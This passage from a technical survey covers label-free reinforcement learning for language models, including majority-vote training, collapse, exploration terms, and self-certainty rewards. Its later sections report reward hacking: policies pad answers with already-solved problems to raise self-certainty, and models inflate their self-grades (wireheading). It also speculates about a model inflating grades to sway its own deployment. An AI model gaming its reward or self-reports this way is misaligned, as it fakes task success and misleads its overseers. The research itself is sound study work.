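*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that training beat a large vote by the starting policy in the original TTRL experiments, which would be impossible if every question settled on the policy's initial majority answer. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy with a majority vote over 64 samples rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, a single sample was right more often than the original vote.

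Their explanation is that a policy learns from a whole batch of questions through shared parameters. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own responses accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that question. If the wrong votes on different questions push the parameters in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, while the correct votes push in a shared direction and add up.

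To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the updates that votes and an answer key would produce from the same responses. They measured the cosine between updates, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For five Qwen and Llama models, the estimated cosine between the average vote update and the average key update was about 1. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the batch update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

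The cancellation can be put in numbers. Let ε be the share of questions with a wrong vote and B the number of questions in the batch. Let ρₑ be the average cosine between the errors on different questions, and ρ the average cosine between their updates under an answer key. If errors and key updates are about equally large, the part of the vote update that points away from the key update has a relative size of

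√(ε·(1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ)/(1 + (B − 1)ρ)).

The table uses ε = 0.3 and ρ = 0.02, values close to those Wilson and colleagues measured on questions with a correct majority.

| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρₑ = 0) | Errors as aligned as the key updates (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Larger batches remove unrelated errors, but errors that share a direction remain at about 0.30 at any batch size. Wilson and colleagues confirmed the difference by corrupting an answer key. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one stayed at about 1. It fell to 0.29 when they chose the same share by a rule based on response length, and was negative when they flipped 31% by that rule.

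The argument therefore holds when a batch contains many varied questions, the policy's mistakes are specific to each question, and the labels come from the current policy. Batches of more than about 50 questions were large enough for Qwen3-4B. The argument should fail when the same misconception recurs across questions, or when training repeats the same questions until their errors accumulate. Sycophancy is a likely example of a recurring error. If the policy sides with a mistaken user in most samples, the wrong votes on those questions all reward the same behavior and would probably reinforce one another.

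Wilson and colleagues' evidence has other limits. The comparison covers only questions with both right and wrong responses, 164 of the first 256 for Qwen3-4B. It leaves out questions that the policy never got right. On those questions, training with an answer key produces no update, but training on a vote can still reinforce a wrong answer. They also followed training for only 20 steps, while the DAPO collapse began after 400. Between steps 8 and 20, the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 84% to 75%.

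Training on labels still gave higher accuracy than training on majority votes. After 20 steps, single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with vote training and 26.2 points with labeled training. The accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote training and to 84.5% with labeled training. Vote training mostly brought single-sample accuracy closer to the accuracy that voting already had. But it also corrected some wrong majorities on problems the policy had not trained on. Of the 66 hardest problems with a wrong majority at the start, 13 had a correct one afterwards. The majority went from right to wrong on only 4.4% of the others.

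Rahman and colleagues found similar tolerance for fixed wrong labels when they replaced some correct labels with the policy's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels replaced, while Llama models and a Qwen model trained on graph problems got worse at 50%. Because the labels were fixed, the policy couldn't raise its reward in these runs just by agreeing with itself.

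The collapses are consistent with this. Giving one answer to every question is an error shared by all of them, because rewarding the ending "1" on any question pushes the policy toward the same behavior. Shafayat and colleagues also used batches of 16 questions, smaller than the size at which shared directions dominate, though errors can cancel across successive batches too.

### What exploration can prevent

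Developers often try to prevent collapse by adding an exploration term, which rewards the policy for keeping its answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how strong this term must be for a single question. If it is weak, only policies concentrated on one answer are stable, and if it is strong, only policies spread over many answers are. At intermediate strengths, the outcome depends on where training starts.

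The exact limits depend on the reward. In one case, each response's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and the exploration term pulls the policy toward giving all n answers equal probability. The lower limit on the term's weight is then 1/n and the upper limit is n/(4(n − 1)), which for ten answers are 0.10 and 0.28. Between them, a question whose most common answer starts with a share M below one half stays spread out if the weight is above

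(n/(n − 1))·M(1 − M),

provided that the other answers start with equal shares. For ten answers and M = 0.2, the weight must exceed 0.18. For M = 0.4 it must exceed 0.27. It takes less exploration to prevent lock-in early than later, when one answer has already pulled ahead. With a majority-vote reward and 16 samples, the two limits rise to 0.36 and 0.77, so a weight that works for one reward may fail for another.

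To keep the policy from collapsing, a bonus for rare answers needs a weight above 1/log(G − 1) in groups of G samples, or about 0.37 for 16 samples and 0.24 for 64. These values apply if the developer adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Adding it afterwards requires a weight two to three times as large. Raising the sampling temperature changes how fast the policy collapses but does not prevent the collapse.

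Exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities, so it cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one. It can keep the right answer among the samples, where a separate verifier might find it. Hwang and Hwang tested this on MATH-500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. A bonus added before the division prevented collapse and raised the share of questions with at least one right answer in 32 samples, but it lowered the accuracy of a single sample. Exploration is therefore useful mainly to a developer who will later select among the samples using a signal other than the vote.

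### How well the safeguards worked

Early stopping has the clearest results against the collapse in which a policy gives the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, with their correct answers, and chose the training step at which accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at the same step. A sample that small can miss a change of a few points, but the collapse was much larger. Early stopping requires some labels, and it doesn't fix questions on which the policy has already settled on a wrong answer.

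Taking the labels from a frozen model removes the incentive to answer 1 to everything, because that answer then earns a reward only on questions whose stored label is 1. Shafayat and colleagues collected majority votes from the starting model once and trained against them. Training was stable and reached accuracy comparable to vote training with changing labels. Wilson and colleagues object that frozen labels are nearly as accurate as current ones but produce far less of the update that an answer key would. This suggests slower learning, but collapse to a single answer is the larger risk in a long run.

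Training only on easier questions also delayed the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of the DAPO set on which the starting model's samples agreed most, a selection that requires no labels. After three passes through this subset, the policy had not collapsed and was about as accurate as one trained with labels on the full set. The subset also worked for a 14-billion-parameter model. The average reward quickly reached about 0.9, so the policy had little left to gain by switching to a fixed answer. Shafayat and colleagues say that longer training could still cause a collapse. High agreement can also mean that the starting model is consistently wrong, so such a subset needs a spot check against known answers.

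A better starting model can make vote training work where it had failed. Rahman and colleagues further pretrained a small Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with complete reasoning. Vote training then improved its accuracy, but it did not when the fine-tuning used only the final solutions. The approach still needs labels, because they kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

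Voting across paraphrases of a question addresses errors that depend on wording. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier method, Co-rewarding, that takes its reward from paraphrased versions of a question or from a slowly updated copy of the policy. They train one policy on the original MATH problems and another on versions rewritten by DeepSeek-R1. They report that rewritten prompts, like differences in model family and size, make the policies' errors less alike and reduce collapse. But a misconception that survives rewording produces the same wrong vote on both versions, and a policy that answers 1 to everything gives the same answer to every paraphrase.

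Training a cohort of different models together weakens the feedback more directly. In Co-RL, each policy's label is the majority vote among another policy's samples, and the policies train simultaneously without sharing parameters. Average scores on seven text benchmarks rose by 3.0% to 7.9% over the starting models and by 0.8% to 2.0% over the strongest label-free alternatives. In the long runs Yang and colleagues plot, TTRL collapsed and the cohort did not. Models from different families shared fewer errors before training and kept disagreeing on more questions during it.

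The two-answer calculation shows that training with a partner can help or hurt. Suppose two policies have equal learning rates and give the right answer with probabilities p₁ and p₂, one above one half and the other below. Each pulls the other toward its own more likely answer, and the one closer to one half crosses it first. On average, both end on the right answer if p₁ + p₂ is above 1 and on the wrong one if it is below 1. A policy at 40% would settle on the wrong answer alone, but with a partner at 70% both become right. With a partner at 55%, both become wrong, although the partner would have been right alone.

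A cohort improves accuracy only if it corrects more wrong answers than it introduces, which is more likely when its members have different weaknesses. A cohort can still collapse, because two policies that both answer 1 to every question receive full reward. But both policies would have to drift toward the same answer, which is presumably why the cohort was more stable.

Equilibrium-based consensus is meant to find the correct answer even when only a minority of one policy's samples reach it. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) link responses that share a final answer, with stronger links when their reasoning uses similar words and the policy assigned their tokens higher average log-probability. The method then repeatedly shifts weight toward responses with strong links until the weights settle, and the answer with the most weight becomes the label.

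All responses start with equal weight, so a larger group has an advantage. If 8 correct responses compete with 24 that share a wrong answer, the correct group wins only if its links are about 3.3 times as strong as those in the wrong group, since (24 − 1)/(8 − 1) ≈ 3.3. Higher confidence in the correct responses lowers that requirement, but the method can fail when the policy is more confident in its wrong answers.

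Across 42 combinations of model and question set, this method raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, and majority voting raised it by 20.4. The table shows some of the results for maths-specialized models, averaged over three runs.

| Policy and questions | Before training | Majority vote | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 31.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 47.9% | 85.0% | 84.7% |
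| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GPQA | 17.6% | 27.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 23.5% | 21.2% | 28.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 18.7% | 51.7% | 51.6% |

The method's gain over voting is small on average and uneven. On GPQA with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a simpler confidence-weighted vote reached 36.2%, well above both. Mehrish and Vascon also report that their method reached the vote's final accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer steps, which saves computation but may make a collapse happen sooner. A policy that gives every question the same answer in the same words would still earn the full reward. Because the links depend on the policy's own token probabilities, training can strengthen them by making the text more predictable, whether or not the answer is right.

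## Training a policy on its own confidence or grades

Training on votes requires final answers that a program can compare. A policy can also be trained on its own confidence or on grades it gives its own work, both of which are available for any text, including code and summaries.

### INTUITOR

In Zhao and colleagues' method, INTUITOR, the policy writes a group of responses to each question, and each response's reward is its self-certainty. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages, as it does with votes.

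GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it discards the size of the differences between rewards. Three responses with self-certainties of 14, 16 and 18 get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do three with 15.99, 16 and 16.01. A difference that is probably noise therefore produces as large an update as a big difference. Training on votes stops updating the policy on a question once all the responses agree, but self-certainty scores almost never tie, so this reward keeps updating it on nearly every question for as long as training runs.

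Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, for 58 steps of 128 problems each, about one pass through the 7,500 training problems in MATH. A comparison run used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) later repeated both runs as baselines for their own reward in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*. The table gives accuracy in percent.

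| Source and reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao: before training | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Zhao: correct answers | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 40.3 |
| Zhao: self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 37.9 |
| Wen: before training | 54.8 | 67.9 | 9.6 | 36.9 |
| Wen: correct answers | 65.6 | 82.0 | 12.3 | 38.2 |
| Wen: self-certainty | 62.4 | 79.7 | 14.9 | 24.5 |

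On maths, a policy trained without an answer key scored within about 3 points of one trained with it in both studies. On programming problems, which neither policy had trained on, the advantage of training without the key shrank from 6.8 points in Zhao and colleagues' study to 2.6 in Wen and colleagues' repeat. Wen and colleagues also found a 12-point loss on the general questions of MMLU-Pro, which Zhao and colleagues did not find.

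Part of the programming gain comes from learning how to respond to a prompt at all. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the starting model answered a programming problem by copying the placeholder comment from the prompt. It still did this after 10 and 20 training steps, but wrote a correct program by step 40. Policies trained on self-certainty also tended to explain a plan before writing code, while those trained on correct answers often started with the code.

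After 10 steps, the policy trained on self-certainty scored 61.8% on MATH-500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, slightly above its final scores. The policy trained on correct answers scored lower at that point, 59.6% and 75.8%, but kept improving.

### A frozen scorer and an updated one

INTUITOR computes self-certainty with the current policy, so the scorer changes after every update. To test whether this change matters, Zhao and colleagues ran a version in which a frozen copy of the starting model scored every response. Both versions used 224 responses per update, seven for each of 32 questions.

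Around step 100, after about 3,200 questions, the policy trained against the frozen scorer began adding another, already solved problem after its answer to each question. Responses suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The run with the updated scorer remained stable.

Appending an easy, fully solved problem to an answer raises its self-certainty because self-certainty is an average over tokens. If the answer's tokens score 15 on average and those of an equally long solved problem score 19, the combined average is 17.

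Updating the scorer may reduce the gain from padding. Training also sharpens the policy's distributions on ordinary answers, which an updated scorer reflects and a frozen one does not. If ordinary tokens now score 18 and those of the solved problem 19.5, the same padding adds only 0.75, which normal variation among responses may hide. The updated scorer also rates only text that it would generate. A frozen scorer rates text that looks less and less like its own, as Gao and colleagues' reward models did when they failed.

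These are reasons for exploitation to be slower, but they don't rule it out. The padding still scores higher in the second case. An updated scorer also allows something a frozen one does not, which is for the policy to raise its reward by becoming more certain about text it already writes. For a single token choice, the rate at which self-certainty changes with the logit of token j is

pⱼ − 1/V,

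where V is the vocabulary size. With four tokens at probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, this is 0.45 for the first and −0.15 for each of the others. Raising self-certainty therefore favors whichever token already leads, whether or not it is a good one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, use this to prove that, in a simplified policy, the reward lowers entropy.

INTUITOR raises self-certainty only indirectly, by treating each response's score as a fixed number and making high-scoring responses more likely. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted the weights to raise self-certainty directly, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

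Other runs with updated scorers also failed. Under Zhao and colleagues' original settings, a 7-billion-parameter model solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one. It did this before training, and training made it worse, so the updated scorer reinforced much the same padding it had seemed to prevent. Zhao and colleagues got stable training by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and drawing more responses per question.

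*Two is better than one* (2026) also computes self-certainty from the current policy. When trained on that reward alone, the policy collapsed to templates of about 100 tokens, with an entropy per token between 0.03 and 0.17. This corresponds to a branching factor, as described earlier, of 1.0 to 1.2 plausible next tokens at each step. In programming, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that self-certainty rose steeply and performance degraded to a similar level regardless of how many responses the policy drew per question. A KL penalty slowed the decline but did not fully prevent it.

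Zhao and colleagues also offer evidence that self-certainty stayed meaningful as a reward. After training, it separated correct from incorrect answers on MATH-500 better than in the policy trained on correct answers. But the test pooled answers to different questions, so the separation may partly reflect which questions were easy, as in Zhou and colleagues' analysis.

### Why a length-neutral signal produced longer responses

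In Kang and colleagues' plot of ordinary samples, self-certainty stayed roughly level as responses got longer, which is part of why Zhao and colleagues chose it as a reward. But the policy's responses grew much longer when it was trained on self-certainty, while a reward based on majority votes hardly lengthened them. Wen and colleagues saw the same growth with self-certainty in a 7-billion-parameter model.

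Some of the extra length was useful reasoning. But if one ordinary response in a thousand ends with an extra solved problem, such responses barely affect the plot, yet training can make them the usual kind.

With the same reward formula, policies wrote longer responses in the INTUITOR runs but short templates in *Two is better than one*. A monitor that flags only growth in length would miss the collapse into short templates, so a tester should watch for sharp changes in either direction.

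Rewards that depend on length fail more predictably. Zhao and colleagues found that rewarding total log-probability quickly shortened responses and lowered accuracy, while rewarding average log-probability lengthened them until training became unstable. Rewarding low entropy led a 1.5-billion-parameter model to repeat a single character whatever the prompt.

### The declines in "No Free Lunch"

Zhang and colleagues trained five models on the same 7,500 problems, also with 128 problems per step, and tested them every 20 steps. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with self-certainty as the reward.

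| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |

Three general-purpose base models ended 5 to 7 points below their starting accuracy. The model specialized for maths kept improving, and the instruction-tuned model got worse from the beginning. On the easier GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B still finished about 2 points above their starting accuracy, so whether a model ends up worse than it started depends on the test.

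The early gain on Qwen2.5-3B came almost entirely from better formatting, and the policy got no better at solving the problems. The prompt asked for the final answer in a box, which is where the grading program read it. At the start, 291 responses to the MATH-500 problems had the right answer, but only 260 of those also had the right format. At step 20, 289 had the right answer, and 288 of those also had the right format.

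By step 40, the policy's reasoning had clearly gotten worse, though probably by less than Zhang and colleagues report. They say the number of right answers fell from 291 to 235. But their own breakdown of the step-40 responses has 261 right and 235 wrong, and 261 matches the measured accuracy of 52.6%, so they seem to have swapped the two totals. If so, the number of right answers fell by about 10% instead of 19%.

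They attribute the loss to a decline in words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to appear where entropy is high and often begin a second line of reasoning. In Qwen2.5-3B, these words became less than half as frequent over 80 steps. A policy that rarely reconsiders writes shorter responses, which helps if its responses used to exceed the length limit but hurts if its first idea was wrong. The explanation fits the pattern, but the words were already becoming less frequent during the first 20 steps, while accuracy was rising.

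### Training length, model or signal

Even after the same amount of training, about one pass through the same problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 61.2% on MATH-500 in Zhao and colleagues' run and 49.6% in Zhang and colleagues'. Differences in training length, signal or starting model cannot explain this gap.

Different settings might explain the difference in results. Zhao and colleagues' prompt told the 3-billion-parameter model to stop as soon as it had written the boxed answer, and the prompt that Zhang and colleagues give lacks that instruction. Zhao and colleagues' paper is also inconsistent about its settings. The main text implies a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for maths and a KL penalty of 0.005, both ten times the values in the table of settings (3 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.0005). Wen and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and got nearly Zhao and colleagues' result, which suggests that the lower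 learning rate is right. No one has published a test of whether these settings account for the difference.

Small steps seem to postpone the decline, but it returns in longer runs. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for two passes and found that accuracy levelled off near its peak. Wen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 198 steps, about three passes given their batch sizes, and accuracy drifted downward in the later steps. The quarter of responses with the highest self-certainty also became less often correct, a direct sign that the reward was becoming a worse measure of quality. Wen and colleagues were promoting a rival reward, but INTUITOR did well in their one-pass results, so the comparison doesn't look biased against it.

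In the widest test, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on about 17,000 competition problems with five rewards computed from the policy's own outputs, tuning the settings for each reward separately. Accuracy rose and then fell under every reward. It fell most slowly under self-certainty and majority voting, and did not collapse under either within one pass through the problems. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, and the two entropy-based rewards led to repetition.

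Tuning the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses changed when the decline began, but nearly every setting still led to a decline. A run that combined the most stable settings, apparently with voting as the reward, still collapsed at about 1,000 steps.

So training length determines whether a developer sees the decline, and the signal and settings affect how soon it comes and what it looks like. The model has the most effect on how much useful training happens before the decline. He and colleagues used votes as the reward to compare base models with versions fine-tuned on example responses. The base versions failed first in both the Qwen and Llama families, and a reasoning-trained Qwen model did not fail during training.

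Zhang and colleagues appear to contradict this, but they measured something different. They argue that base models benefit more because their entropy is higher at the start. They blended the weights of Qwen2.5-3B with those of its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Blends with a starting entropy of 0.49 or more improved, and those at 0.44 or less hardly did. A base model has more to gain at first because it has not yet learned to follow the format, while a tuned model has little to gain from learning the format but may train for longer before it breaks down.

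Instruction-tuned models can also improve with this kind of training. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved on MATH from 43.6% to 47.6% when rewarded for self-certainty and to 49.4% when rewarded for correct answers. The untuned version stayed near zero, probably because it could not follow the chat format.

With formatting no longer an issue, He et al. trained a policy on each of 25 problems separately, using average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the policy more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

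They then trained on six problems for which the highest-reward response was usually wrong, and the policy's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. The same two had changed in the first experiment, so the policy was probably already close to solving them. Still, the result shows that rewarding wrong answers can improve other answers, as Wilson and colleagues found for votes.

### Finding out how long a model will last

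He and colleagues suggest choosing among models before a full training run by counting the steps until the reward almost never agrees with the answer key. Seven models trained with votes as the reward, under deliberately unstable settings, reached that point after 14 to 195 steps. The models that took longer also gained more from later training on correct answers. The test used less than a fifth of the tokens that full training on correct answers would have.

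The test needs labels because its measure compares each reward with the correct one, although He and colleagues describe it as needing none. A developer without labels would have to use another sign of trouble to decide when to stop training, such as a sudden change in length.

The early gain can still be useful to a developer who has labels. Zhao and colleagues trained for one pass on self-certainty and then one on correct answers. This reached 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% for two passes on correct answers. Averaging the two rewards in a single pass gave 63.2%, slightly below the 63.6% from correct answers alone. Switching rewards after the first pass also limits how long the policy can exploit self-certainty.

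Several groups have tried to fix the reward instead. *Two is better than one* adds agreement among the final answers as a second reward. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* replaces the average with votes, comparing responses by their ranked certainty levels, and uses the resulting reward selectively. Both changes make it harder for one very certain stretch of text to determine the reward, but so far the only evidence that they keep working comes from the papers' own experiments.

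### When the policy's own grade is the reward

A policy's confidence is a by-product of writing the response, but the policy writes its grade directly. If it is rewarded with that grade, it can write a higher one. Researchers call this wireheading, which means interfering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves instead of seeking food.

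Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove when this is the best strategy. Their model is an agent that acts repeatedly and receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on what it observes, which may differ from what is true. They assume that:

1. some action a_w always brings an expected reward of 1, whatever the true state;
2. honest work on the task brings an expected reward of at most r, which is below 1;
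3. a_w is always available.

Let γ be the discount factor, the weight given to a reward one step later. Choosing a_w every time earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ), the most any strategy can earn. Doing the task once and then behaving optimally earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

1 − r,

so manipulation is strictly better at every step. With r = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the two totals are 10 and 9.2.

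The proof is short because it relies mostly on the first assumption. It is useful as a checklist, since a developer can remove the guarantee by breaking any one of the assumptions. A policy that is usually wrong can gain the most by cheating, while one that already gets every answer right (r = 1) has no strict incentive to cheat.

Africa and Ting tested this under three conditions, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Training cycled through 100 examples over 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote an answer, received a reward and updated its weights.

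| Condition | Does the policy grade itself? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | True score |
| Grade ignored | Yes | True score |
| Self-grade | Yes | The policy's own grade |

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from what the grade controls. For summaries, the true score was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

With Llama on summaries, the reward in the self-grade condition rose to about 0.95, while the true score stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. When the grade was the reward, this inflation was about 0.92 for summaries and about 0.20 for film reviews.

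The lemma explains the high grades but not the poor summaries. When the grade is the whole reward, the quality of the summary doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't favor good summaries. But the update applies to the answer's tokens as well as the grade's, so any summary that happened to come with an above-average grade becomes more likely, and the policy can drift toward worse summaries by chance. This doesn't always happen, since Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

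### A grade that controls nothing

Much of the grade inflation disappeared when the policy still graded itself but the reward ignored the grade. On summaries, which have no clear right answer, inflation fell from 0.92 to about 0.55, still a large gap. On the other two tasks, it was near zero or negative.

That 0.55 gap is hard to interpret. ROUGE gives low scores to good summaries that use different words from the reference, so a policy that grades a decent summary at 0.75 when its ROUGE score is 0.20 may be using a different scale. Ignoring the grade also does not push the policy to lower it. Making the grades accurate would require rewarding accuracy, for example with the Brier score, which again requires an answer key.

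Africa and Ting tested two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three small tasks, where a model could cheat by outputting a single number. They suggest that larger models might resist inflating their grades or exploit them more subtly. A model that understood how developers use its grades could also inflate them to influence its own deployment, even if the grades didn't affect its reward, but their experiment doesn't test for that.

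Self-grading can work better when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues trained two small models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Each model wrote a solution and then, under a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct. Around step 200, these self-assigned rewards became less accurate as the policy found wrong solutions that passed the check. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the true success rate kept rising.

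The starting model mattered again. The instruction-tuned version of the smaller model rose from above 60% to over 80% and worked with both checking prompts that He and colleagues tried, while the base version worked with only one. Countdown is a favorable case, since checking a solution takes only arithmetic and a short program could do it without error. Results on it are little evidence about summaries, where the grader has no such procedure to follow.

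### Self-rewarding language models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy using its own grades but does not reward it for giving high grades. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, then grades each one under a separate judging prompt. The highest- and lowest-graded responses form a preference pair for DPO, and the tuned policy repeats the process, both writing and grading the new responses.

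The update applies only to the responses, so it doesn't directly reward generous grading. But the preference data will favor any feature of the responses that the judge overrates. The policy's responses grew longer from round to round, as one would expect if the judge favors length.

The normal model from the worked example on testing shows roughly how fast a length bias can grow. Suppose the policy writes four responses per prompt, their lengths have a standard deviation of 80 tokens, and the grade correlates 0.4 with length. On average, the highest-graded response is then 0.41 standard deviations longer than the mean and the lowest-graded one 0.41 shorter, a difference of about 66 tokens. DPO trains the policy to write longer responses, so the next round starts from longer ones. The bias therefore accumulates over rounds, whereas a fixed policy would show it only once. The judge also changes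 between rounds, so a test of the original judge may not describe the one that grades the third round.

Length also complicates the evaluation, because a model judge that favors long responses will count added length as an improvement. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a model compares responses to everyday instructions, and its later length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if the responses were equally long. Zhao and colleagues used this version to evaluate INTUITOR, which raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 3.7 to 7.1, so the gain is not simply due to longer responses.

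Another correction changes the training data. Meta-Rewarding (2024), a follow-up method, favors the shorter response among those with nearly the highest grade. It also has the model judge its own judgments, so that its grading improves along with its writing. The length rule works because someone had already noticed that responses were growing longer. A bias toward confident wording or lists would pass through the same loop unless the developer measured it separately in each round against raters outside the model.
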